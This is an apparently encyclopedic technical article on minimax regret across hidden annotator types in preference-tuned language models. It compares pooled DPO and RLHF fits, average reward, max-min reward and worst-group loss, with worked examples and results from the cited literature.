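# Minimax regret across annotator groups in preference-tuned language models

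## Preference tuning, annotator types and regret

Minimax regret across annotator groups is a target for training language models on human choices when one model must serve several groups with conflicting preferences. A group's regret is how much it loses by getting the shared model instead of one made for that group alone, and the target is to make the largest regret as small as possible. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) proposed this target in *Direct Preference Optimization With Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, along with a method for finding the groups when there is no record of who belongs to which. In a revised version, published at the AISTATS conference in 2026 with the added subtitle *The Necessity of Ternary Preferences*, they also examine what kind of data makes it possible to find the groups.

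A language model is first trained to predict the next word. *What Broke & Why*, a 2026 book on the later stages of training, describes the result as a model that continues a text rather than answering it. Developers then train it further. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good responses to instructions. In preference tuning, it learns from pairs of its own answers, with a record of which one people preferred. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the result, for instance by running tests on code. According to *WildTrace* (2026), current recipes typically combine supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and a form of preference tuning called direct preference optimisation (DPO), which usually comes after the fine-tuning.

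Automatic checkers work well for mathematics and code, but many of the tasks people give a model can't be checked this way. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) names customer service, teaching and safety-critical decisions as areas where a reliable verifier is difficult or impossible to specify, so developers rely on human judgement. Two careful judges can disagree on such tasks without either being mistaken, and the training method has to handle that disagreement.

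### From comparisons to a reward

In the usual procedure, described in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the developer gives a fine-tuned model a prompt x, draws two responses from it, and asks an annotator which is better. Each entry in the dataset holds the prompt, the preferred response y_w and the rejected response y_l. One reason for collecting data in this form is that people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one themselves. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts the cost of good human data at hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and notes that as of 2026 no open model has come with fully open human preference data. Outsiders can therefore seldom see how much the annotators behind a given model disagreed.

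A comparison records which response won and nothing about by how much. To get from choices to quantities, developers need a theory of how people choose, and the common one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ),

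where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function. If the two rewards are equal, the choice is a coin toss. A gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives it 88%, and a gap of 6 gives it 99.75%. A unit of reward is thus a unit of log-odds, and a strong preference, in this model, simply means a consistent one: somebody with a gap of 6 picks the other response about once in 400 comparisons.

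The theory behind such formulas describes a single person's choices. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) traces it to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce's work on individual choice. Applying the formula with one reward function to a dataset from many annotators also assumes that they all want the same things.

With the formula in hand, the older method of preference tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), proceeds in two steps. Developers first train a reward model, often the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. They choose its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average over the dataset of

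−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ).

They then train the language model to produce responses that score well. In this setting the language model is a *policy*, a rule π that gives each response a probability for each prompt. The model before preference tuning is the *reference policy*, π_ref. The policy should maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL( π ‖ π_ref ),

where the expectation runs over prompts and over the policy's own responses. The second term is a penalty for leaving the reference policy. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as π favours responses that the reference policy would rarely give. The constant β sets the price of straying.

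Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for responses like those it learned from, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. They also criticize the procedure for the computation it requires, since the developer has to train more than one model and keep sampling responses during training.

### DPO and the reward inside a policy

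DPO reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. It starts from the fact that the penalised objective has an exact solution. For any reward r, the best policy is

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all possible responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. The best policy, in other words, takes the reference policy and scales each response up or down according to its reward. For a real language model Z(x) is too expensive to estimate, and the formula is hard to use as it stands. Rafailov and colleagues turned it round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

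r(x, y) = β log[ π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β log Z(x),

and subtracting the same line for a second response to the same prompt gives

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = β log[ π_r(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x) ] − β log[ π_r(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) ].

The troublesome Z(x) has gone, and the Bradley-Terry model needs nothing but the difference. A developer can therefore put the policy where the reward model used to stand and fit it to the choices directly. The DPO loss is

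L(π) = −E[ log σ( β log[ π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] − β log[ π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ] ) ],

with the expectation over the recorded comparisons. Each training step raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, and it moves the policy more on comparisons that the policy currently gets wrong. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as the older method on controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue.

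The quantity β log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] is the policy's *implicit reward*. Suppose β is 1 and tuning has doubled the probability of one response and halved that of another. Their implicit rewards are then 0.69 and −0.69, and the gap of 1.39 corresponds to an annotator who prefers the first response 80% of the time. Anyone who has both the tuned policy and the reference policy can compute these numbers for any pair of responses without asking an annotator.

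Neither the policy nor any number of comparisons can determine the last term, β log Z(x). Adding 100 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the gaps between rewards unchanged, so annotators would make the same choices with the same probabilities. The best policy also stays the same, because the numerator and Z(x) grow by the same factor. The reward is therefore determined only up to a constant for each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues treat rewards that differ only in this way as equivalent. They prove, under mild assumptions, that every set of equivalent rewards has a member of the form β log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ], so DPO can represent any pattern of preference that the Bradley-Terry model allows. Developers who train explicit reward models commonly set the constant by shifting the scores to average zero, but this convention adds no information about the annotators. The data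 can support the claim that an annotator values one response 2 units above another, but not that she values it at 5.

### Types, type-specific policies and regret

Preference tuning as described so far does not allow for annotators who want different things. Shirali and colleagues consider a separate reward function for each person impractical at scale, especially with finite data, so they group people into types. An *annotator type* is a hidden group whose members share one reward function. In one of their examples, the first type gives a long summary a reward of 4 and a short one 0, and a second type does the reverse. A type need not match any demographic group, so it can include both old and young annotators, and two members of one household can belong to different types.

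Chidambaram and colleagues assume a fixed number K of types. Each type k has a reward function r_k and a *type share* η_k, the fraction of annotators who belong to it. An annotator makes all her choices according to the reward function of her type, and the dataset does not record which type that is. Over the whole population, the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ is then a weighted average of Bradley-Terry probabilities:

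P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = Σ_k η_k σ( r_k(x, y₁) − r_k(x, y₂) ).

One could instead ask annotators to rate each answer separately on helpfulness, safety and other qualities. Chidambaram and colleagues object that such ratings cost more. They also object that the designer must choose the qualities before collecting any data, and may leave out the real source of disagreement, which could be cultural or political.

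The *type-specific policy* π_k is the policy that maximises the penalised objective for r_k alone. If the developer knew every annotator's type, she could obtain π_k by running DPO only on the choices of type-k annotators. Shirali and colleagues mention two obstacles to giving each user whichever of the K policies suits her. The developer may not know which type a user belongs to, and on some matters a common standard of truth or safety may matter more than individual taste. In either case, one policy has to serve everybody, and the developer needs to measure how badly it serves each type.

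Regret supplies one. The regret of type k under a policy π is the expected reward that the type loses when π replaces its own policy:

R_k(π) = E[ r_k(x, y) with y drawn from π_k ] − E[ r_k(x, y) with y drawn from π ].

Both terms average over the same prompts, so a constant added to the reward of every response to a prompt enters both and cancels. DPO leaves such constants undetermined, but they do not affect the regret. Regret here measures a loss to a group. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, and Kim and colleagues use the word differently, to model annotators as judging behaviour by how far it falls short of the best available.

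A developer can average the regrets of the types, weighting each type by its share of the annotators. The policy that minimises this average also maximises average reward, because the first term of each regret does not depend on π. Shirali and colleagues argue that average reward is the proper objective for a mixed population. Under it, a serious loss to a small type is acceptable whenever the gains to the other types are larger, with gains and loss both weighted by share. Chidambaram and colleagues instead seek the policy whose largest regret for any type is as small as possible. Gains to other types then cannot offset the loss of the type that is worst served relative to what it could have had. This objective also ignores the shares, so a type with 5% of the annotators counts as much as a type with 60%.

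### An example with two responses

In a simple example, two types of annotator compare responses A and B to a single prompt. Type 1 makes up 60% of the annotators and values A 2 units more than B. Type 2 makes up the other 40% and values B 6 units more than A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a type 1 annotator picks A in about 88% of comparisons, while a type 2 annotator almost always picks B.

If we ignore for now the penalty for leaving the reference policy, each type's own policy always gives the response that type prefers, and the regrets are round numbers.

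| | Share | Preference | Regret if the policy always gives A | Regret if the policy always gives B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 60% | A over B by 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Type 2 | 40% | B over A by 6 | 6 | 0 |

The larger annotator type prefers A, and the smaller type prefers B by a wider margin. A single reward fitted to everyone's choices scores A slightly higher, while the minimax-regret policy is more likely to choose B.

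Restoring the penalty changes the figures a little. If β is 1 and the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, type 1's own policy gives A only 88% of the time, because moving all the way to A would add more penalty than reward. A policy that always gives B then has a regret of about 1.76 for type 1 instead of 2, and one that always gives A has a regret of about 5.99 for type 2 instead of 6. For type 1, always giving A yields about 0.24 units more reward than its own policy, which is a compromise between reward and penalty. Because regret counts only reward, it is negative in this case. Chidambaram and colleagues count negative regret as zero. As β shrinks, the type-specific policies approach certainty and the regrets approach the whole numbers in the table.

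## What a policy fitted to pooled preferences optimises

A model tuned on everyone's pooled choices does not, in general, maximise average reward. In the example with two responses, it favours the one with the lower average reward.

Let p be the fraction of all comparisons between A and B that A wins. In a mixed population p = Σ_k η_k σ(Δ_k), where Δ_k is type k's reward for A minus its reward for B. A developer who fits one reward function, with a gap of d between A and B, minimises

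−p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(d)).

The derivative with respect to d is σ(d) − p, so the loss is lowest where σ(d) = p. The pooled fit therefore reproduces the share-weighted average of the types' choice probabilities. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) derives the same result for a whole dataset by rewriting the loss as the KL divergence between the averaged choice probabilities and the fitted ones, plus a term that the developer cannot change. The same argument applies to DPO, where d is the gap between two implicit rewards.

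To maximise average reward, the developer would need d = Σ_k η_k Δ_k, the average of the gaps themselves. The two averages can differ in sign.

| | Share | Gap (A minus B) | Chance of choosing A | Share × gap | Share × (chance − ½) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 60% | +2 | 0.881 | +1.2 | +0.228 |
| Type 2 | 40% | −6 | 0.002 | −2.4 | −0.199 |
| Population | | | 0.529 | −1.2 | +0.029 |

On average B is worth 1.2 units more than A, but the pooled fit scores A 0.12 units above B to match A's win rate of 0.529. With β = 1 and a reference policy that gives both responses equal probability, the pooled policy gives A 53% of the time, while the policy that maximises average reward minus the penalty gives it 23% of the time. Lowering β widens the difference. At β = 0.1 the pooled policy gives A 76% of the time, and the other policy almost never does.

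The cause is the shape of the logistic curve, which is nearly straight around zero and flat at both ends. Type 2's gap is three times type 1's, but a choice probability cannot fall below zero, so type 2 can lower A's win rate by at most 0.2. If type 2's gap grew from 6 to 60, the average gap would go from −1.2 to −22.8, but A's win rate would drop by only about 0.001.

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives a starker case, in which 70 per cent of users prefer an option by 1 unit and the rest dislike it by M units. The pooled fit picks the option however large M becomes, so the average loss has no limit. The paper also shows that if rewards are linear in some features of the response, and the feature differences between paired responses follow a normal distribution, the pooled fit points in the direction of a weighted average of the users' preference vectors. Each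 user's weight is the average variance of her choices, so users who are less sure get more weight. The weight falls in inverse proportion to the strength of the preference, so weight times preference levels off at a ceiling, as type 2's pull does in the table. The formula therefore does not support the paper's claim that the pooled fit ignores the most confident users altogether in the limit.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) note in *Distributional Preference Learning* that discounting extreme preferences can be good or bad depending on the setting, and that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A developer may therefore want a ceiling on influence, but she should choose it knowingly, and the pooled loss imposes one whether she wants it or not.

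### More than two responses

With three or more responses, a single reward function usually cannot match every pooled win rate, and the fit has to compromise. Suppose the dataset covers all pairs equally often and the reward of each response is free to take any value. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to r(a) to zero gives, for every response a,

Σ_{b≠a} σ( r(a) − r(b) ) = Σ_{b≠a} P(a ≻ b).

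The left side is larger for responses with a higher fitted reward, so the fitted rewards rank responses by their average win rate against the others. Voting theorists call this score the Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooled reward learning always ranks responses this way, and Shirali and colleagues extend the result to DPO's implicit reward.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the consequence with an assistant for college applicants. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The pooled reward therefore ranks answers without that information higher, even though the information matters a great deal to low-income users and is only a minor inconvenience to the rest. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the pooled ranking can differ from the average-reward ranking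 even when, for every pair, most choices go to the response with the higher average reward, so the problem is not confined to outvoted minorities.

In the summarisation example of Shirali and colleagues, one type wants long summaries and another wants short ones. Both give their favourite length a reward of 4, medium summaries 1 and the remaining length 0. A third type, as common as each of the others, gives medium summaries 1 and the rest 0. Long and short summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, and medium ones have 1. But medium summaries win 50.3% of comparisons against either rival, so DPO ranks them first, even though no type gives them a reward above 1.

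A response's Borda count also depends on how often it is compared with each of the other responses. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, raising a third response's share of the data from 2% to 4% is enough to reverse the ranking of the other two, and more data of the same kind would not help. To see how often this could happen with real opinions, they estimated rewards for political groups from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each answer option appeared in comparisons could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136. The comparisons were hypothetical, because Pew's respondents had answered survey questions, not judged pairs of model responses.

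The evidence from actual preference labels compares labels collected under different instructions, rather than labels from different groups of people. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, raters judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each half and a pooled model on both. They tested the models on pairs containing a safe response and a jailbroken one, meaning a response to a prompt that got round a model's safety training. The harmlessness model scored the jailbroken response higher in 3.7% of pairs, the helpfulness model in 52.4%, and the pooled model in 25.1%. They then trained a model that estimates a spread of rewards for each response instead of a single number. Scoring each response by the low end of its spread reduced the rate to 13.4%, with accuracy on helpfulness about 2 points below the pooled model's.

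### How far average utility can fall

No method can correct the fault from anonymous comparisons alone, because different populations can produce the same data. If A wins 52.9% of the time, the population may be the one in the table, for which B is better on average, or it may consist of identical people who all prefer A by 0.12. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for annotators who always choose the response they value more, and Shirali and colleagues prove one for any continuous model of choice, including Bradley-Terry.

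*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much this ignorance can lower average utility. It assumes that each person's utility for each response lies between 0 and 1, and that she prefers x to y with probability σ( s·(u(x) − u(y)) ), where a large s means that people choose consistently. The paper writes β for s, but this is not the β that sets the penalty for departing from the reference policy. With unlimited data and in the worst case over populations, a method's *distortion* is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy it produces, so a distortion of 1 is perfect.

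With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s)).

This is the slope of the logistic curve at zero divided by its average slope between zero and s, so it measures how far the curve departs from a straight line. It is 1.08 for s = 1 and 3.01 for s = 6, and it approaches s/2 for large s. The proof uses a small minority who have utility 1 for a special response and 0 for the rest, and a majority who have utility 0 for the special response and a tiny utility for the rest. If s = 6, the tiny utility is 0.01 and the minority is about 2.9% of the population, then every pair of responses splits 50–50. The special response has three times the average utility of any other, but no method can tell which response it is because the data are indistinguishable from coin tosses.

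A better method than pooling can reach this limit. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy that no permitted rival would beat in more than half of comparisons, and Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion equals the lower bound. For RLHF and DPO they obtain worse figures:

| | Best possible | RLHF and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on leaving the reference policy | about s/2 | at least about s, at most of order s² |
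| KL limit on leaving the reference policy | about s/2 | can grow exponentially in s |

The exponential result requires a mismatch between the comparison data and the reference policy. Almost all the comparisons involve a popular response c that the reference policy hardly ever produces, and the KL limit prevents the tuned policy from producing it much more often. The tuned policy therefore has to choose between a and b, but their rewards reflect mainly how each fared against c. A tiny group that loves b can give it the higher reward even though a has far higher average utility. Developers avoid this mismatch if they collect comparisons between responses drawn from the reference policy itself, and for that case Gölz and colleagues know of only the milder lower bound of about s. The exponential result is therefore more relevant to training on old or borrowed preference data than to the usual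 procedure.

Distortion also depends on where each person's utility scale starts. The two-response example fits the framework with s = 6 if type 1 has utilities of 1/3 for A and 0 for B, and type 2 has 0 and 1. Average utility is then 0.2 for A and 0.4 for B, so a policy that always gives A has a ratio of 2. Raising both of type 1's utilities by 2/3 changes no choice, but the averages become 0.6 and 0.8, and the ratio falls to 1.33. Regret does not depend on where the scale starts because it is the difference between the averages, which is 0.2 in both cases.

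### Repairs that keep the average as the target

Anonymous comparisons are not enough to maximise average reward, so a developer with that goal must collect more information or assume more about people. Shirali and colleagues take the first approach. If the dataset contains pairs of judgements by the same person, the developer can estimate how much the reward gaps vary across the population and add a correction to the DPO loss. The resulting policy is closer to the one that maximises average reward, but it is still an approximation.

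An exact method exists if a member of every type judges every comparison and the types are equally common. The developer keeps only the comparisons on which all the types agree. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that everyone picks A and not B, given that they agree, are

Π_k σ(Δ_k) / Π_k σ(−Δ_k) = exp( Σ_k Δ_k ),

and the exponent is the number of types times the average gap. DPO with a rescaled gap can then recover the policy that is best for average reward. The price is in data. With two equally common types whose gaps are 2 and −6, they agree in only 12% of comparisons, and the developer discards the other 88%. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types this waste is unavoidable. Any loss that leads to the right policy must ignore every comparison with a disagreement, provided that it depends on the prompt and responses only through the policy and the reference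 policy. They call this a tension between *consistency*, arriving at the right answer with unlimited data, and *sample efficiency*, making good use of the data one has. The way out is to give up direct tuning, train a reward model for each type, average the rewards and relabel the dataset with the result. That uses all the data but requires knowing the types, and the developer has to train and store several models.

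They tested the exact loss on Llama-3-8B with three simulated annotator types, which preferred long, short and medium-length text. Ordinary DPO's implicit reward agreed with the average reward on 67.4% of test pairs, and the corrected version's agreed on 71.7%. However, the experiment leaves out the main drawback, because the simulation redrew the three types' choices for each pair until they agreed.

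Aouad and colleagues instead add an assumption. Their *sign estimator* replaces the usual loss with one that counts only whether the fitted reward ranks the winner of each comparison first, and ignores by how much. It tries to follow the majority of choices on each pair. This gives the ranking by average reward if individual preferences are distributed symmetrically around the average, with each deviation as common as its opposite. The method needs no information about who the annotators are. In a simulation with language-model personas modelled on real people, where symmetry was not guaranteed, it cut disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. The 2026 ICML version of *The Sign Estimator* also reports results on real human feedback, where the method predicted preferences more accurately than the standard loss and several methods that model user groups.

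Symmetry does not hold in the two-response example because the two types differ in size and type 1 lies 3.2 units above the average gap while type 2 lies 4.8 below it. A wins 52.9% of comparisons, so the sign estimator picks A, as does the pooled fit. The sign estimator also picks the medium-length summary in the example with three types. It can correct errors that come from compromising between many pairs, but not errors that arise because a smaller group has stronger preferences.

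### The loss to a single type

Chakraborty and colleagues measure how much one group loses from pooling, regardless of the average. If F_u(π) is the penalised objective with type u's reward, their *alignment gap* is F_u(π_u) − F_u(π_pooled), a regret that includes the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. It is never negative, because π_u maximises F_u. With β = 1 in the two-response example, the pooled policy has an alignment gap of 0.38 for type 1 and 2.49 for type 2. The regrets in reward alone are 0.70 and 3.16.

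Their Theorem 1 puts a floor under this gap:

alignment gap ≥ [ λ / (64 β² L) ] · ε (1 − η_u) / D².

The floor is higher for types with a smaller share η_u. The factor ε measures how unusual the type is. It is the distance between the choice probabilities of u and those of another chosen type j, minus the largest distance between j and any type other than u. The theorem applies only where ε is positive. It also assumes that the reward is linear in a set of features. D is the greatest length of a feature vector, and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the feature matrix, which is close to zero when some features are nearly redundant. L is a constant from the part of the proof that deals with the curvature of the penalised objective. The penalty coefficient β appears because a weaker penalty lets the policy move further towards a reward that is wrong for type u.

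In the example, ε is 0.878 for both types, and ε(1 − η_u) is 0.35 for type 1 and 0.53 for type 2. The theorem ranks the types correctly but is a poor guide to the size of the loss. Distances between choice probabilities cannot exceed 1, so ε would hardly change if type 2's gap were 60 instead of 6. The proof also has a problem, because the paper's sketch bounds the gap by the square of the error in the reward. This would yield the square of ε(1 − η_u), which is smaller than the value in the theorem and so a weaker guarantee.

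Chakraborty and colleagues' theorem, which they call an impossibility result for alignment with a single reward, shows that a distinctive group does worse under the pooled policy than under a policy of its own. The same is true of almost any shared policy when groups disagree, including the max-min policy they propose as a remedy. The theorem therefore shows a loss from sharing one model, but gives no reason to think that pooling distributes this loss worse than another rule would.

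### When pooling is harmless

If all annotators have the same reward function, the pooled fit recovers it. If the types differ but all prefer A to B, the pooled fit also ranks A above B. Small disagreements cause little distortion, because the logistic curve is almost straight near zero. At s = 1 the best possible distortion is 1.08, and Gölz and colleagues give an upper bound of 1.17, the square of that, for pooling without a KL limit.

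Strong disagreement can be harmless too. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the pooled ranking matches the average-reward ranking if people's deviations from the average are independent and identically distributed across responses, and a mild further condition holds. Random annotator error may produce deviations like these, but disagreement between types usually does not, because someone who dislikes one blunt answer tends to dislike the next.

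The right policy depends on the size of the reward gaps between responses, so a correct ranking does not guarantee it. Suppose two equally common annotator types prefer A to B by 1 and by 5. The average gap is 3, but the pooled win rate of 86% corresponds to a gap of only 1.83. At the same β, the pooled policy therefore stays closer to the reference policy than one that optimises average reward.

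Agreement within a group helps more when the method uses a better rule than pooling. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the Nash approach to groups that the developer names in advance and can recognise when the model is in use. Each group gets the optimal distortion bound. If a group's members share a favourite response and the policy may move far enough from the reference policy to give it, that group's distortion approaches 1. In a test on human ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group had a distortion of 1.08, against 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning. The method gives different responses to different users, so it does not help when one policy must serve hidden types.

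Even where pooling maximises average reward, it can leave one type with a large regret. If the shares in the two-response example change to 90% and 10%, the average gap becomes 1.2 in favour of A, and the pooled fit also ranks A first. A policy that always gives A then has the highest average reward, but type 2's regret under that policy is still 6.

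## How minimax regret differs from max-min reward and worst-group loss

Several training targets protect the worst-off group, but they define "worst-off" differently. Minimax regret compares the reward a group gets with the reward it would have got from its own policy. Max-min reward considers only the reward the group gets. Worst-group loss measures how badly the policy predicts its members' choices.

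| Target | The developer looks for the policy π that |
|---|---|
| Minimax regret | minimises max_k { E[r_k under π_k] − E[r_k under π] } |
| Max-min reward | maximises min_k E[r_k under π] |
| Worst-group loss | minimises max_k L_k(π) |

Here L_k is the DPO loss on the choices of type k alone. Chakraborty and colleagues take max-min reward from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses worst-group loss. Like minimax regret, neither objective depends on the type shares.

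### The two-response example solved

In the two-response example, type 1 prefers A to B by 2 units and type 2 prefers B to A by 6. Let q be the probability that the shared policy gives A, and ignore the penalty for leaving the reference policy. Type 1 then has a regret of 2(1 − q) and type 2 a regret of 6q. Raising q lowers type 1's regret and raises type 2's, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

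2(1 − q) = 6q, which gives q = 0.25.

Both types lose 1.5 units. The answer would be the same if type 1 made up 99% of the annotators, or 1%.

The policy has to randomise to achieve this. If it always gave the same response, its best choice would be B, with a maximum regret of 2. The two types' regrets are equal only on average, because three-quarters of responses give type 1 a regret of 2 and the remaining quarter give type 2 a regret of 6.

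If type 1 prefers A by a units and type 2 prefers B by b units, minimax regret chooses A with probability q = a/(a + b), and each type loses ab/(a + b). Raising type 2's gap from 6 to 60, which hardly changes the pooled fit, cuts A's probability from 25% to about 3%. Minimax regret does not limit the influence of a strong preference, but the other type can never lose more than its own gap, which is 2 units for type 1.

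Restoring the penalty changes the solution slightly. With β = 1 and an even reference policy, the shared policy gives A 22% of the time, and each type loses 1.32.

The other targets give quite different policies in the same example. The table omits the penalty, uses an even reference policy, and sets each type's reward for its less preferred response to zero.

| Target | Probability of A | Regret of type 1 | Regret of type 2 |
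|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0% | 2 | 0 |
| Minimax regret | 25% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Worst-group loss | 50% | 1 | 3 |
| Max-min reward | 75% | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Pooled fit | 100% | 0 | 6 |

Compared with the average-reward policy, minimax regret raises the share-weighted average loss from 1.2 to 1.5 and lowers the largest loss from 2 to 1.5. All these figures depend on the assumption that a unit of reward means the same for both types.

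### Max-min reward and the position of zero

Max-min reward gives A three times as often as B, whereas minimax regret gives B three times as often as A. With the zeros set as in the table, a policy that gives A with probability q yields 2q for type 1 and 6(1 − q) for type 2, and the smaller of the two is highest when they are equal, at q = 0.75. Type 1 can get at most 2, so it counts as the poorer type, and the policy gives up type 2's larger gains to help it.

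Chidambaram and colleagues make the same point with two users and three responses.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of user 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Reward of user 2 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Lowest reward | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Largest regret | 10 | 0.01 | 9 |

Max-min reward picks response 3, and minimax regret picks response 2. User 1 has the lower reward under both responses, so max-min reward picks the one that gives user 1 more. The 2024 version of their paper mistakenly explains this choice as an attempt to maximise user 2's reward, but user 2 gets 10 from response 2 and only 1 from response 3. The corrected explanation strengthens the case against max-min reward, because it shows that the method accepts a loss of 9 for user 2, who cares about the choice, to gain 0.01 for user 1, who hardly does.

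The max-min choice also depends on the additive constants that preference data leave undetermined. Adding 20 to each of user 1's rewards leaves the regrets unchanged, but it makes user 2 the worse off under every response, so max-min reward switches to response 2.

Setting each type's lowest reward to zero doesn't fix the problem with max-min reward in the three-response example. Chidambaram and colleagues consider this change and point out that the example already has this form. The change is also hard to apply to a language model, because the worst possible response is probably some string of gibberish or abuse that no annotator ever judged, and the data provide very little information about its reward.

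The reference policy is a better place for the zero. The developer would score each type by its gain over the model before preference tuning,

E[ r_k under π ] − E[ r_k under π_ref ].

The unknown constants cancel here as they do in regret, and the developer can estimate the second term by sampling from the reference policy. Max-min reward therefore doesn't have to depend on an arbitrary zero, which answers the argument from unknown constants.

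In the two-response example with an even reference policy, type 1 gains 2q − 1 and type 2 gains 3 − 6q. Any q other than 0.5 makes one of these gains negative, so maximizing the smaller gain selects the reference policy, and preference tuning achieves nothing. This problem is less severe with many prompts, because a type that loses on one prompt can gain on another.

The three-response example shows a problem that more prompts may not fix. Suppose the reference policy gives each response a third of the time. If the tuned policy had to pick a single response, it would now pick response 2, as it would under minimax regret. But a policy can mix responses, and the mixture with the highest minimum gain gives response 3 about 70% of the time. Each user then gains 0.007 over the reference policy, although user 2 could have gained 6.33. User 1 cannot gain more than 0.01 under any policy, so maximizing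 the minimum sacrifices nearly all of user 2's possible gain to give user 1 a fraction of 0.01.

A developer could also set the zero at the reward each type gets from its own policy. A type's reward under any policy is then the negative of its regret, so maximising the lowest reward is the same as minimising the largest regret. The statistician Leonard Savage gives a version of this equivalence as an exercise. One can therefore see minimax regret as max-min reward with this zero for each type, and the dispute between the two targets as a dispute over where to set the zero.

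### Savage's argument for regret

*Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (Vayanos, Ye and colleagues, 2020) cites a 1951 article by Savage for the regret criterion. Savage gives his fullest account in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954; revised edition 1972), where he considers one person who must act without knowing the state of the world. He minimises the gap between what the person gets and what she could have got had she known the state. He calls this gap "loss" and thinks "regret" too charged with emotion, because it suggests that the person will find out what she missed.

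Abraham Wald, who founded the minimax theory of statistics, had worked with the negative of income instead. Savage thinks this is untenable and gives the example of a ladder that may be defective. Replacing the ladder costs 1 unit whether or not it is defective. Using it costs 10 units if it is defective and brings in 1 unit if it is sound. Someone who wants the highest guaranteed income replaces the ladder, because the worst outcome is −1 if they replace it and −10 if they use it.

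Savage objects that under the max-min rule, no test of the ladder, however informative, could change her mind. Suppose a free test is right nine times in ten. If she follows it and the ladder is defective, her average income is −1.9, which is worse than the −1 she can guarantee by ignoring the test and replacing the ladder. Minimax regret gives a more sensible answer. Replacing a sound ladder has a regret of 2, and using a defective one has a regret of 9. Without the test, she can limit her largest expected regret to 1.64 at best, by randomising between the two actions, but following the test lowers it to 0.9.

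When annotator types replace states of the world, the defective ladder corresponds to a type that gets little reward from any response. A max-min policy prioritizes that type, even if it can barely raise its reward. Puppe and Schlag (2006) describe the general form of this problem as a central objection to max-min, which focuses on the state with the lowest payoffs regardless of how low they are. An egalitarian may reply that the worst-off type should come first however little one can do for it. That reply requires comparing reward levels between types, but preference data contain only reward differences.

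Vayanos and colleagues compared the two criteria on a problem where the position of zero is not in doubt. A system asks one user to choose between pairs of items and then recommends an item, while still unsure how much the user values each attribute. The worst case runs over everything that this user might want, given her answers. On randomly generated data, the two versions had these average results on normalised scales:

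| Questions and recommendation chosen for | Worst-case utility | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| Max-min utility | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Minimax regret | 0.75 | 0.53 |

Each criterion did better on its own measure. Choosing minimax regret lowered the guaranteed utility by 0.09 and the largest regret by 0.05, but the two scales differ, so comparing these numbers can't establish which criterion is better. The comparison involves a single user with unknown tastes, and groups with known and conflicting tastes could produce a much wider gap, as in the two-response example. Still, it shows that the criteria lead to different choices even when the zero point is undisputed. Vayanos and colleagues also found that the criterion affected which questions were best to ask.

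### Why prediction loss favours the undecided

Worst-group loss doesn't depend on where each group's reward scale has its zero, because the DPO loss depends only on differences in reward. Ramesh and colleagues minimise the highest average DPO loss among the groups. During training, each group's weight grows with its accumulated loss, and groups with larger weights have more effect on the policy. A further correction prevents groups with few comparisons from falling behind.

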